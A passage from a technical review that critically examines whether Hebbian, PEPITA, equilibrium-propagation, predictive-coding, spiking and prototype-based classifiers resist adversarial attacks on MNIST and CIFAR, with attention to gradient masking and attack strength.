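| SoftHebb | 2,000 | Softmax | 97.80% |
| Backpropagation | 2,000 | Softmax | 94.38% |
| Backpropagation | 2,000 | ReLU | 98.65% |

SoftHebb was the most robust in both comparisons, so neither learning features without labels nor using a softmax is enough to match its robustness. Moraitis and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the representations SoftHebb learns.

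The controls don't fully support that conclusion. K-means also stores averages of similar images, so its features should resemble SoftHebb's. But the robustness test used ReLU units for K-means and PCA, because with a softmax their clean accuracy was only 53.64% and 28.55%, respectively. The comparison with SoftHebb therefore changed both the features and the activation. If K-means features are similar to SoftHebb's, the difference in robustness may come from the competition between units or from the scaling of the weights. SoftHebb features with ReLU units would have been a useful control.

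The backpropagation network with a softmax is also a weak comparison. Its clean accuracy was 3.4 points below SoftHebb's, even though the researchers tried training it for 300 passes, so it had probably not learned the task well. In the main comparison, the ReLU network was only 0.85 points more accurate than SoftHebb on clean digits, which is too small a gap to explain a fourfold difference in budget.

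Input normalisation may also contribute to SoftHebb's advantage. Dividing an image by its length cancels any change that makes all the ink fainter or darker by the same factor. It is unclear whether the backpropagation networks also received normalised images. If they did not, part of the advantage may come from this step, which anyone could add to an ordinary network.

The meaning of ε depends on whether the attack changes the image before or after normalisation. A typical MNIST digit has a Euclidean length of about 9, so dividing by that length reduces a fully inked pixel from 1 to about 0.11. A change of 0.063 to the normalised image would be more than half the value of a fully inked pixel, yet Moraitis and colleagues describe the change at that budget as hardly perceptible. The attack therefore probably changed the original pixels, which would make the budgets comparable with those in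 other MNIST studies.

### Could the competition be hiding the gradient?

Winner-take-all competition can cause gradient masking, because a small change in the image may suddenly replace one winner with another. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) uses this effect deliberately. Its activation function keeps the k largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the gradient unreliable at many points. The paper reports that networks with this activation were more robust to white-box attacks than ordinary networks in every case tested.

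*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) studied this defence because it took gradient masking to an extreme. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that later white-box attacks, which used 400 PGD steps and averaged gradients for a better estimate, showed that the defence was vulnerable. These networks used standard training methods, so the competition alone was enough to mislead the original attacks.

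A similar problem appears in digit networks that do not use backpropagation. In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) attacked a hard winner-take-all network that learns prototypes with labels. When the perturbations came from a convolutional network, at ε = 0.3, it still got 85.8% of the MNIST digits it had previously classified correctly right. They then designed an attack for this network that replaced the hard choice of a winner with a softmax when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 31.7%.

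*On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) also found gradient attacks ineffective, in this case on spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. It used an attack based partly on transfer instead.

SoftHebb is less likely to have this problem because its competition is already soft, but a softmax inside a network can still saturate. To check for this in groups of networks that average their outputs, *Strength in Numbers* (2018) removed each network's softmax during the attack and kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling.

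A rough calculation suggests that PGD can still use SoftHebb's gradients. Once the weights have settled, they are averages of images with no negative pixels, so every match lies between 0 and 1. With b = 1,000, and ignoring the biases, one unit's output can be at most 1,000 times another's. Differences of this size make parts of the gradient small but don't round them to zero, and PGD uses only the sign of each entry.

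PGD could still get stuck, and Moraitis and colleagues report neither a black-box attack nor one adapted to the competition. Square Attack, or PGD with a smaller b in the gradient calculation, would be an easy way to check. Until someone runs such a test, SoftHebb's 50% accuracy at 64/255 is an upper limit on its accuracy under attack, although probably a less misleading one than the feedback-alignment results.

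### What later studies found

Three later studies also compared Hebbian learning with backpropagation. *Investigating Robustness of Biological vs. Backprop Based Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested Hebbian networks on several datasets with added noise. *Exploring Biologically Inspired Mechanisms of Adversarial Robustness* (Holzhausen, Merlid and colleagues, 2024) studied the Krotov-Hopfield rule on colour images. Inoue and colleagues tested their own rule and the Krotov-Hopfield rule on MNIST. The table compares their tests with those of SoftHebb.

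| Study | Images | Test | Backpropagation baseline | Signs that the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moraitis and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Noise; PGD, 200 steps, 5 restarts | ReLU and softmax networks of equal size | Number of steps and step size tuned; accuracy falls with budget |
| Zhou and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and others | Added noise | Convolutional networks | Not applicable to noise |
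| Holzhausen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Noise; FGSM; PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | One hidden layer, with and without penalties for smoothness | PGD beats FGSM, and FGSM beats noise; accuracy falls with budget |
| Inoue and colleagues | MNIST | FGSM; PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 | Same architecture, no negative weights | PGD beats FGSM; accuracy falls with budget |

The three studies that used gradient attacks pass some of the basic checks for gradient masking, but none reports a black-box attack or a test on adversarial images transferred from another model.

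Zhou and colleagues found that Hebbian networks outperformed conventional ones by up to 18% on noisy CIFAR-10 images. Reducing the capacity of the Hebbian networks' representations lowered their robustness by up to 16%, so capacity seems to matter nearly as much as the learning rule in these tests. But tolerance of noise is little evidence of robustness to adversarial attacks.

Under the Krotov-Hopfield rule, the winning unit moves towards the image, one lower-ranked unit moves slightly away from it, and the others don't change. Holzhausen and colleagues trained a hidden layer this way and added a readout trained with labels. The resulting network was the most robust of their five under noise, FGSM and PGD, but also the least accurate on clean images.

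Two details of their test may favour the Hebbian network. They measured each network only on images it had classified correctly before the attack, so the least accurate network may have had an easier set of images. Their PGD attack was also short. Ten steps of ε/10 add up to ε, so a pixel that starts at its clean value can reach the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. A longer attack with restarts might narrow the gap.

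Inoue and colleagues got a different result for the Krotov-Hopfield rule. On MNIST, the accuracy of a network trained with it declined gradually under FGSM but dropped sharply under PGD. The backpropagation network's accuracy dropped sharply under both. With their own rule, accuracy stayed stable under PGD up to about ε = 0.1 and then declined steadily. Ordinary convolutional networks misclassify nearly every digit at that ε, so the difference is substantial if it persists under stronger attacks.

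The two studies used different images, and Inoue and colleagues did not allow negative weights, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But the results show that findings about robustness from one Hebbian rule, or one experiment, cannot be generalized to all Hebbian learning.

Inoue and colleagues attribute the advantage to partial patterns. Their rule for the hidden layers is

Δwⱼ = η zⱼ (x − Σₖ zₖwₖ)

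where zⱼ is the output of unit j. SoftHebb subtracts only a unit's own weights, but this rule subtracts a reconstruction of the image from all the units together. Each unit therefore learns from what the layer has not yet captured, which encourages the units to divide a digit into parts. The Krotov-Hopfield units in the same study stored whole digits, and their network did worse under PGD.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the one for SoftHebb, whose weights settle at averages of whole digits. If both networks really are robust, robustness requires neither weights that resemble whole digits nor weights that resemble parts of them. The Krotov-Hopfield result also suggests that weights resembling whole digits do not guarantee robustness.

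### Which ingredient matters?

Small weights are one candidate, because Hebbian rules usually limit the length of each unit's weights. Holzhausen and colleagues show how this limits a layer's sensitivity. If σ is the activation and aᵢ is the input to hidden unit i, a small change in pixel j changes the unit's output at the rate

Jᵢⱼ = σ′(aᵢ) Wᵢⱼ

These rates together form the Jacobian. Smaller weights give a smaller Jacobian as long as the slopes σ′ stay bounded, so a small perturbation changes the hidden layer less. Their experiment fits this account. A backpropagation network with a penalty on large weights came second in robustness, ahead of one with a direct penalty on the Jacobian, and both were more robust than the network without a penalty.

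But small hidden weights don't guarantee robustness, though they can help, because later steps can amplify a change in a hidden unit's match. For a SoftHebb unit with weights of length 1 and a digit of length 9, an L∞ perturbation of 0.1 can change the match by at most 0.1 × 28 / 9, or about 0.3, if we treat the digit's length as fixed. With b = 1,000, this can multiply the unit's share relative to the others by about eight. The readout can then amplify the change further, because its weights have no such limit.

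A closely related explanation is that the Krotov-Hopfield network responds more smoothly to changes in the image. Holzhausen and colleagues plotted the size of the Jacobian around an example image. The Krotov-Hopfield network had much lower values than the ordinary backpropagation network, and the values changed more gradually from place to place. However, the two networks with penalties on their weights or Jacobian had even lower values and were less robust than the Krotov-Hopfield network. A further penalty, which forced the hidden layer's variation to follow a pattern seen in the visual cortex of mice, also reduced the Jacobian but gave no extra robustness. A small Jacobian is therefore only part of the explanation, and Holzhausen and colleagues also credit smoothness and limited weights with only part of the effect.

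The evidence that sparse activity improves robustness is weaker. In *Layerwise Hebbian/anti-Hebbian (HaH) Learning In Deep Networks*, Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow encouraged a few units in each layer to respond strongly and suppressed the rest, reasoning that small disturbances affect strong responses less than weak ones. Their network handled a range of corruptions on CIFAR-10 substantially better than an ordinary one. But it also used a Hebbian training objective, competition and limits on weight length, so the result does not show how much sparsity contributed. The k-winners-take-all networks were also sparse, but their apparent robustness depended on misleading gradients.

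In Inoue and colleagues' experiments, about 90% of the weights were zero both in the network trained with their rule and in the backpropagation network without negative weights, but only the backpropagation network lost accuracy sharply under PGD. Sparse weights alone therefore can't explain the difference in robustness.

Training without labels could help for another reason. Backpropagation gives weight to any pixel that helps separate the classes, even slightly, and Tsipras and colleagues showed that an attacker can change these weakly useful pixels to fool a classifier. A Hebbian unit that averages similar images instead gives large weights to pixels that often have ink, whether or not they help distinguish a 4 from a 9. This would also explain why Hebbian networks tend to be slightly less accurate on clean digits.

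Learning without labels cannot be enough to explain SoftHebb's robustness, since the K-means and PCA controls also learn without labels and were less robust. Labels are not necessarily harmful either, because Cekic and colleagues used them throughout training. SoftHebb itself needs labels for its readout, which can learn to rely on small differences between hidden units. A direct test would train the hidden layer with backpropagation on SoftHebb's normalised images, fix the length of each unit's weights at 1, and keep the same softmax and readout. If that network were as robust as SoftHebb, the Hebbian rule would matter mainly as a way of controlling the weights.

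## Do other substitutes for backpropagation give robustness?

Hebbian rules train a hidden layer without using the network's error. Several other learning rules use the error but send it to the hidden layers without backpropagation's backward pass. PEPITA adds the error to the image, equilibrium propagation uses it to nudge a network that has already settled, and some local rules for spiking networks send it through random matrices. Studies of all three report that the resulting networks resist attacks better than networks trained by backpropagation.

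### PEPITA: learning from a second forward pass

Giorgia Dellaferrera and Gabriel Kreiman introduced PEPITA in *Error-driven Input Modulation* (2022). For a digit x with correct answer y, one training step works like this:

1. Run the network on x, record each layer's output hᵢ, and compute the error e = p − y.
2. Multiply the error by a fixed random matrix F and add the result to the image, which gives x′ = x + Fe.
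3. Run the network on x′ and record the new outputs hᵢ′.
4. Update the weights of each hidden layer by −η (hᵢ − hᵢ′) h′ᵢ₋₁ᵀ, and those of the output layer by −η e h′ᵀ, where h′ is the last hidden layer's output.

If a ReLU unit in the first hidden layer is active in both passes, its output changes by exactly the corresponding entry of W₁Fe. PEPITA therefore uses −W₁Fe where backpropagation would use W₂ᵀe, and it learns well if the two vectors point in similar directions. When Dellaferrera and Kreiman replaced Fe with random noise, accuracy was above chance but much lower, so the direction of the change to the image matters.

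In *Intrinsic Biologically Plausible Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Tristany Farinha, Ortner and colleagues compared PEPITA with backpropagation on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units. They attacked both with PGD, using 40 steps of 0.1 and a budget of ε = 0.3. Unlike Akrout, they computed the input gradient through the network's own weights, because an attack through F would have been too weak. The table shows MNIST accuracy in per cent.

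| Training images | Learning rate chosen for | Backpropagation: clean | Backpropagation: PGD | PEPITA: clean | PEPITA: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean accuracy | 98.58 | 2.50 | 98.16 | 0.06 |
| Clean | Accuracy under attack | 94.22 | 92.72 | 97.69 | 97.56 |
| With PGD examples | Clean accuracy | 98.73 | 89.93 | 98.18 | 97.30 |
| With FGSM examples | Clean accuracy | 98.93 | 86.25 | 98.00 | 97.81 |

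The paper's best-known result comes from a further comparison of adversarially trained networks. Tristany Farinha and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples with PEPITA and with backpropagation, using 13 learning rates for each. They chose the rates so that the two sets of networks had similar clean accuracies, from about 96% upwards. On average, PGD lowered accuracy by 0.26 points for PEPITA and 8.05 points for backpropagation. Training the backpropagation networks for twice as long did not eliminate this difference. Without adversarial training, and with the learning rate chosen in the usual way, PEPITA gave no protection.

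### Why the PEPITA figures are probably too high

Using the exact gradient rules out Akrout's mistake, but a correct gradient can still be useless if the network's outputs saturate. Several results suggest this happened.

Raising the learning rate from 0.255 to 0.378 took PEPITA's accuracy under PGD from 0.06% to 97.56%, although its training included no attacked digits. Accuracy rose almost as much with backpropagation, from 2.50% to 92.72%, when the learning rate went from 0.123 to 0.378. Attacks have reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network to 88%, and a larger learning rate alone seems unlikely to make an ordinary network more robust than that. It could, however, easily produce large weights and saturated outputs. Choosing the learning rate by accuracy under PGD favours networks on which PGD fails for any reason, including a missing gradient.

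The results on colour photographs are even less plausible. The paper gives the same budget of 0.3 for all its datasets, enough to make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Yet PGD lowered the accuracy of a PEPITA network trained on clean photographs only from 41.82% to 41.73%. A loss this small would be very surprising even if the program had standardised the pixels, which would shrink the budget to about 0.075 on the scale from 0 to 1.

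The loss function may explain the problem. These networks end in a softmax and train on the squared error between the probabilities and the correct answer. If a network gives the right label a probability of 0.99 and one other label the remaining 0.01, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the right label's score is about 0.01 in size. The slope of the squared error (with the usual factor of ½) is only about 0.0002. In single precision, the squared-error gradient rounds to zero once the right label's score leads by about 52, half the lead at which the cross-entropy gradient does. If the attack used the training loss, it could lose its gradient much sooner than usual.

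Tristany Farinha and colleagues suggest instead that networks trained with backpropagation are more exposed to attacks because the error signal that reaches the first hidden layer in training is also the one that an attack passes on to the pixels. But the attack depends only on the trained weights and the image, and PEPITA's drop to 0.06% shows that learning without this signal isn't enough to protect a network.

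They used only FGSM and PGD, and left other white-box and black-box attacks to future work. Square Attack, or PGD on the scores before the softmax, would be quick to run on a network this small. Without such a test, the difference between 0.26 and 8.05 points is weak evidence that PEPITA improves robustness.

### Equilibrium propagation: learning from a nudge

An ordinary network computes its answer in one forward pass. A network for equilibrium propagation also has connections running backwards, so each layer responds to the layers above and below it, and the whole network has to settle before it gives an answer. Leaving out the units' response function, layer n updates its state s by

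sₙ ← Wₙ sₙ₋₁ + Wₙ₊₁ᵀ sₙ₊₁

Training first lets the network settle with the image held fixed. It then adds a small force of strength β that pushes the output towards the correct label, and lets the network settle again. In the symmetric version of the rule, a third phase pushes the output away from the label with equal strength. The change to the weight between units i and j is

Δw = (η / 2β) (sᵢ⁺sⱼ⁺ − sᵢ⁻sⱼ⁻)

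where + and − mark the states after the pushes towards and away from the label. If two units settle at 0.6 and 0.5 after the first push and at 0.6 and 0.4 after the second, then with β = 0.1 the weight grows by η × (0.30 − 0.24) / 0.2 = 0.3η. Each weight needs only the activity of the two units it connects.

The rule is closer to backpropagation than it looks. Zach (2025), in *Strengthening the Internal Adversarial Robustness in Lifted Neural Networks*, explains that the updates become equivalent to backpropagation's as β shrinks to zero, under mild conditions. With a larger β, one form of this training resembles adversarial training inside the network:

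min over θ of max over z of [ L(z) − U(z)/β ]

Here z is the activity of all the units, and U measures how far it differs from what the forward pass would produce. Taking the maximum finds a disturbance of the hidden layers that raises the loss, whereas ordinary adversarial training disturbs only the pixels. A larger β allows a larger disturbance.

Zach trained networks on 5,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes. A larger β made the outputs less sensitive to the inputs, but it also slowed learning considerably. The curves for MNIST were similar. With 50,000 training images, the effect of β was much less consistent. The differences from backpropagation generally fade with more data or longer training, because once the network fits its training images, the slope of the loss is almost zero and barely disturbs the activity. So if equilibrium propagation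 makes networks much more robust, the settling is a more likely cause than the weight updates.

### Attacking a network that settles

A settling network computes its answer from the image through many repeated updates, so an attacker has to carry the gradient back through all of them. If the attacker stops the network too early, the result is the gradient of an unfinished answer. The gradient may also vanish if the network has settled so firmly that small changes to the image no longer affect it.

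Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, attacked such a network after different numbers of updates. Its four convolutional layers took part in the settling, and a final layer read out the answer. For the first three updates, its accuracy was no better than guessing, because the signal had not yet reached the last of those layers. PGD became more effective as the network ran for more updates, until its effectiveness levelled off at about 60 to 70. If settling destroyed the gradient, more updates should have made the attack weaker.

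Deep equilibrium models are a related design in which an attacker can easily go wrong. They compute the state z at which a single layer reproduces its own output, z = f(z, x), usually with a general-purpose solver that keeps no record of its steps. The exact gradient of that state is

dz/dx = (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x

Computing the inverse takes a long time for a large network, so an attacker may approximate it. In a one-unit example with f = 0.9z + 0.1x, the exact slope is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, while differentiating only the last update gives 0.1. The sign is still right here, but with thousands of units the approximation can shrink some directions far more than others, so the attack may change the wrong pixels.

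Researchers expected deep equilibrium models to be robust because a settled state should counteract small disturbances. Mansingh and colleagues report that experiments did not confirm this, and that earlier tests using approximate gradients had raised concerns about gradient masking. Researchers now often combine these models with adversarial training because settling alone does not protect them.

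### How much robustness equilibrium propagation adds

Mansingh and colleagues tested classifiers on colour photographs rather than digits. They averaged accuracy over PGD, AutoAttack, Square Attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack at all the strengths they tried. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.58 for a network trained with equilibrium propagation, 0.43 for an ordinary convolutional network, and 0.60 and 0.61 for two adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unattacked images, but equilibrium propagation did not.

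The advantage shrinks quickly as the budget grows, which the averages don't show. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. The adversarially trained networks had L2 training budgets of 0.5 and 1.0.

| Network | Clean | PGD, L2 0.31 | PGD, L2 1.0 | Square, L∞ 3/255 | Square, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88 | 31 | 11 | 62 | 13 |
| Equilibrium propagation | 88 | 63 | 15 | 81 | 47 |
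| Adversarially trained, 0.5 | 82 | 79 | 35 | 82 | 50 |
| Adversarially trained, 1.0 | 74 | 76 | 52 | 77 | 55 |

Compared with the ordinary network, equilibrium propagation doubled accuracy under the smaller PGD attack but added only four points under the larger one, where the more robust adversarially trained network kept 52% accuracy. Its advantage over the ordinary network was still 34 points under the gradient-free Square Attack at 8/255, so gradient masking can't explain the whole difference. Differences of a few points mean little, because Square Attack used only 600 images and the last network scored higher under weak attacks than on clean images, which should not happen on the same images.

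The results for AutoAttack, the strongest attack in the study, are less reliable. For equilibrium propagation on CIFAR-10, the four accuracies under L∞ AutoAttack are identical to those under L2 PGD, which looks like a copying error. If it is one, the average of 0.58 may be wrong too. CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, has separate figures for the two attacks. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, equilibrium propagation scored 51% and the ordinary network 38%. At 8/255, the standard budget for colour images, equilibrium propagation gave no protection, scoring 6% against the ordinary network's 7%.

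Mansingh and colleagues also describe the perturbations that fooled the network as semantic, meaning that they change an image in ways people can understand. They take this as a sign that the network learns meaningful features. Their evidence is a set of example photographs, some with an L2 change of 3.0. That is much larger than needed to fool the network on most images, since a change of 1.0 already reduced accuracy to 15%.

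The comparison also can't separate the effect of the learning rule from that of the settling. The ordinary network had no feedback connections, and it applied batch normalisation to each convolutional layer's outputs. A better control would be the same settling network with weights trained by backpropagation through its settling updates. If that control did as well under Square Attack as the original settling network, the robustness would come from the architecture rather than the learning rule.

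### Predictive coding on digits

Predictive coding networks also settle. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the network settles by adjusting its activity to reduce the prediction errors. It then changes each weight in proportion to the error at one end and the activity at the other.

Predictive coding may hardly differ from backpropagation as a learning rule. *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2020) trained matching convolutional networks with each method on colour images, including house numbers, and found almost identical accuracy. The predictive-coding updates stayed close to the true gradient throughout training, but took roughly 100 times as much computation. If the updates are nearly the same, there is little reason to expect the trained weights to be more robust when used in an ordinary network. Any benefit would have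 to come from letting the network's activity settle on each new image.

Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, used a predictive-coding network to clean attacked digits before an ordinary classifier labelled them. They fixed the attacked image at the input until the network settled, then released it so the network could change the pixels to reduce its prediction errors. The predictive-coding network had trained on only 6,000 digits and was itself a poor classifier, with 74.22% accuracy on clean digits.

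On digits that the predictive-coding network normally gets right, Carlini-Wagner images fooled a fully connected classifier 79.9% of the time before cleaning and 15.4% after. For a convolutional classifier, the rate fell from 74.0% to 11.6%. On digits that the predictive-coding network normally gets wrong, the rates after cleaning were 53.3% for the fully connected classifier and 37.8% for the convolutional one. Weighting the two groups of digits by their share of the test set gives overall rates after cleaning of about 25% and 18%, respectively.

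Cleaning helped much less against FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD. It reduced the convolutional classifier's error rate only from 22.4% to 16.5%, averaged over the three attacks and measured on digits the network normally gets right. Ganjidoost and Orchard call the method ineffective against these attacks. Their stated budget of 0.75 can't be on the usual scale from 0 to 1, because an undefended classifier would then misclassify nearly every digit.

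A likely reason for the difference is that a Carlini-Wagner image normally lies just past the boundary between two labels, so a small correction can bring it back. More importantly, every attack targeted the ordinary classifier alone, so the results measure how well the system removes perturbations that were designed without accounting for the cleaning. An attacker who knew about the cleaning could compute the gradient through the settling steps, as Mansingh and colleagues did, and search for a perturbation that the cleaning doesn't remove.

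Predictive feedback has had limited success on larger networks. *Predify* (2021) added it to existing deep networks and reported that robustness to targeted attacks improved as the feedback ran but stayed far below that of the best defences. Mansingh and colleagues object that these tests ran for very few steps, which could make the results misleading.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a much better result on photographs, using a newer system that combines predictive training with an encoder whose units oscillate. The system's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 76.63% under the version of AutoAttack for networks that make random choices. It doesn't use adversarial training, but its clean accuracy is lower than that of large adversarially trained networks. This version of AutoAttack averages gradients over repeated runs but leaves out the gradient-free Square Attack,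 so the score doesn't rule out gradient masking.

### Why spikes have no ordinary gradient

A spiking unit adds up its input over time, loses part of the total at each step, and sends a pulse when the total passes a threshold. With input a, decay d and threshold V, the total at step t is

uₜ = d uₜ₋₁ + a − V sₜ₋₁

where sₜ₋₁ is 1 if the unit fired at the previous step and 0 otherwise. Take d = 0.5 and V = 0.9, values that Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *Toward Spiking Neural Network Local Learning Modules Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used on MNIST. With a constant input of 0.65, the total is 0.65 at the first step and 0.975 at the second, so the unit fires. It fires again at the fifth step.

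Any input between 0.60 and 0.72 gives the same spikes over these five steps, so the slope of the output is zero throughout this range. Just above 0.72, the second spike jumps from step 5 to step 4. Neither the flat stretch nor the jump gives an attacker a useful gradient.

Attackers get around this with a surrogate gradient. They run the network forward with real spikes, but on the backward pass they replace the threshold's slope with that of a smooth curve, which is BPDA applied to spikes. They also have to carry the gradient back through every time step. A simpler version ignores spike timing and uses each unit's average firing rate.

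### Spiking networks with local learning rules

Lin and Sengupta trained spiking versions of LeNet with four learning rules. The table shows clean accuracy in per cent for the networks without recurrent connections.

| Rule | How the error reaches a hidden layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Back through the network's own weights | 99.31 | 74.50 |
| Feedback alignment | Back through random matrices, layer by layer | 99.08 | 71.16 |
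| Direct feedback alignment | Straight from the output through a random matrix | 98.27 | 68.20 |
| Local error | From the layer's own loss, through a random readout | 97.94 | 63.20 |

Lin and Sengupta first attacked each network with FGSM, using the same feedback that had trained it. The networks trained by the three rules with random matrices lost less accuracy than those trained by backpropagation, especially on CIFAR-10. But they then showed that the random matrices were weakening the attack. They took a network trained by backpropagation and replaced its weights with random matrices in the attacker's backward pass, one layer after another. The network stayed the same, yet each replacement made FGSM less effective, until the effect levelled off at four layers.

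To solve this, they copied the trained weights into a second network with the same structure, computed the gradient there by backpropagation with surrogate slopes, and used the resulting images to attack the original. Because the copy has the same weights and structure, this is a white-box attack with the correct feedback path, although they call it a hybrid attack and describe it as exploiting transfer. For a network trained by backpropagation, it is the same as the ordinary attack.

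The hybrid attack was the strongest on both datasets. It also did more damage than the original attacks in a three-step PGD version, in a black-box version that began with a separately trained network, and on non-spiking networks. Lin and Sengupta limit their final claim of greater robustness to attacks that use each rule's own feedback or average firing rates. At least part of the local rules' apparent advantage was therefore gradient masking, the same problem as in Akrout's feedback-alignment test.

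Some of the advantage may be real, but this is hard to judge because they report the share of clean accuracy that an attack removes, which favours less accurate networks. On CIFAR-10, an attack that removes half of the local-error network's accuracy leaves 31.6%, while one that removes 55% of the backpropagation network's accuracy leaves 33.5%. Their measure would rate the backpropagation network as less robust, although it remains more accurate under attack.

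Spiking networks also resisted the hybrid FGSM attack better than ordinary ones, and recurrent spiking networks generally did better than those without recurrent connections. Lin and Sengupta suggest that reducing activity to spikes filters out small perturbations, much as rounding the pixels of a digit does. That is plausible for MNIST, but the attack on the spiking networks may also have been weaker because it relied on a surrogate slope, which is only an approximation. Their PGD attack was also short. Its three steps of 0.07 add up to 0.21, while their largest MNIST budget was 96/255, or 0.38. They didn't run a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack, which could help show whether the spikes filtered out the perturbations or the attacks were weaker.

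### Which advantages survive

Of these methods, only equilibrium propagation has kept a clear advantage over an ordinary network against both exact-gradient and gradient-free attacks. That advantage is limited to colour photographs and mostly to small perturbations, and it may come from the way the network settles to equilibrium rather than from the learning rule. PEPITA kept its advantage on digits under PGD with exact gradients, but the results suggest that saturation disabled the attack. For spiking networks trained by local rules, correcting the feedback path made the attacks stronger, and the networks still need to be tested with a gradient-free attack. So none of the digit results shows that replacing backpropagation with one of these rules makes a classifier harder to fool.

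## Do classifiers that compare a digit with prototypes or generated images resist attack?

A nearest-prototype classifier stores one or more typical images of each digit and gives a new image the label of the closest one. It compares pixels directly, without hidden layers, so researchers can calculate the smallest change that alters a label with simple geometry instead of relying on an attack to find it.

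### The shortest route to another label

Suppose an image x lies at distance d_a from prototype a, which has the right label, and at a larger distance d_b from prototype b, which shows another digit. The points equally far from a and b form a flat boundary, at right angles to the line between them. The smallest L2 change that takes x to this boundary has length

(d_b² − d_a²) / (2‖a − b‖₂)

and points from a towards b.

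In a two-pixel example, the prototypes are a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the input is x = (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances from x to a and b are 0.05 and 1.45, so the smallest change that makes x equally far from both has length 1.40 / 2.83 = 0.495. This change subtracts 0.35 from the first pixel and adds 0.35 to the second, giving (0.55, 0.55).

With 784 pixels, the same change fades the ink that only a has and adds the ink that only b has. If a is a 4 and b is a 9, it starts to close the top of the 4. The perturbation therefore resembles the other digit whatever its size. We can infer from a recognisable perturbation that the classifier compares whole digits, but we need the perturbation's length to judge how robust the classifier is.

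For an L∞ budget, *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) replaces ‖a − b‖₂ in the formula with ‖a − b‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the pixels. The same classifier can therefore look strong under one norm and weak under the other. Suppose two blurred prototypes differ by 0.4 at 100 pixels and the image is identical to a. The smallest L2 change needed to reach the decision boundary is 2.0, which is large for MNIST, but the smallest L∞ change is only 0.2. The L∞ attack changes all those pixels by the same amount, so it loses the shading that helps people recognise a digit.

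With many prototypes per digit, the attacker must bring the image closer to b than to every prototype of the right digit. Voráček and Hein also solve this problem exactly, in about half a second per image for L2. Earlier work used a lower bound that is quicker to compute, (d_b − d_a)/2. The formula above equals that bound multiplied by (d_a + d_b)/‖a − b‖₂, which is never less than 1 and is large when both prototypes are far from the image. On one set of MNIST prototypes, this lower bound averaged 0.39, while the exact smallest change averaged 1.99.

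### How robust learned prototypes are

Voráček and Hein trained 400 prototypes per digit to push the decision boundaries away from the training images. Clean accuracy was 97.3%, and exact robust accuracy was 75.5% at an L2 budget of 1.5 and 56.1% at 2. The learned prototypes were clearly more robust than a classifier that stores all the training images, which has 96.9% clean accuracy but 52.1% and 23.7% robust accuracy at those budgets. At 1.58, a common budget for certified networks, the learned prototypes reached 73.0%, higher than every non-random certified network in the comparison.

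The same classifier kept 85.8% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.1, where many ordinary networks fail on nearly every digit. To do well at 0.3, Voráček and Hein had to measure the distance to the prototypes in L∞ as well. That version has 94.7% clean accuracy and a proven accuracy of 78.7% at 0.3, where the best certified networks reach about 93%.

Three years earlier, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) had attacked several classifiers of this kind with white-box and black-box methods in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*. Generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ) uses gradient descent to move prototypes so that each training image is closer to a prototype of its own digit than to a prototype of any other digit. In the tangent version, each prototype can also vary in 12 directions, such as slant. The matrix version learns its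 own distance measure. Each cell gives the median smallest change found by any attack, then the accuracy at the stated budget.

| Classifier | Prototypes per digit | Clean | L2, ε = 1.5 | L∞, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | – | 99% | 1.5 / 50% | 0.12 / 0% |
| GLVQ | 1 | 83% | 1.5 / 49% | 0.11 / 2% |
| GLVQ | 128 | 95% | 2.1 / 68% | 0.19 / 5% |
| Tangent GLVQ | 10 | 97% | 2.2 / 77% | 0.19 / 4% |
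| Matrix GLVQ | 49 | 93% | 0.6 / 3% | 0.04 / 0% |

The first four rows are consistent with the geometry. More prototypes improve robustness, and the gain over the ordinary network is clearer in L2 than at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The ordinary network did much better here than the one Schott and colleagues attacked, which kept only 8% accuracy at the same L2 budget. The attacks here may have been weaker, or training on shifted and rotated digits may have helped.

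The last row is surprising because matrix GLVQ also compares images with prototypes, yet it is far easier to fool than the ordinary network. It multiplies the difference between image and prototype by a learned matrix before measuring its length, and that matrix can magnify differences in pixels that hardly matter to a person. In a two-pixel example, the prototypes are a = (0, 0) and b = (1, 0.1), and the image is at a. Under ordinary distance, the attacker needs a change of 0.50, nearly all of it in the first pixel. If the matrix multiplies the second pixel by 10, a change of 0.10 is enough, nearly all of it in the second pixel, where the prototypes barely differ. The prototypes are the same in both cases, so robustness here depends on how the classifier measures distance as much as on what it stores.

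### Dense associative memory

Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, studied a network that can be tuned gradually from shared features to prototypes. It holds 2,000 memories, each with 784 weights for the pixels and ten for the labels. For an image v, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1, the output for label α is

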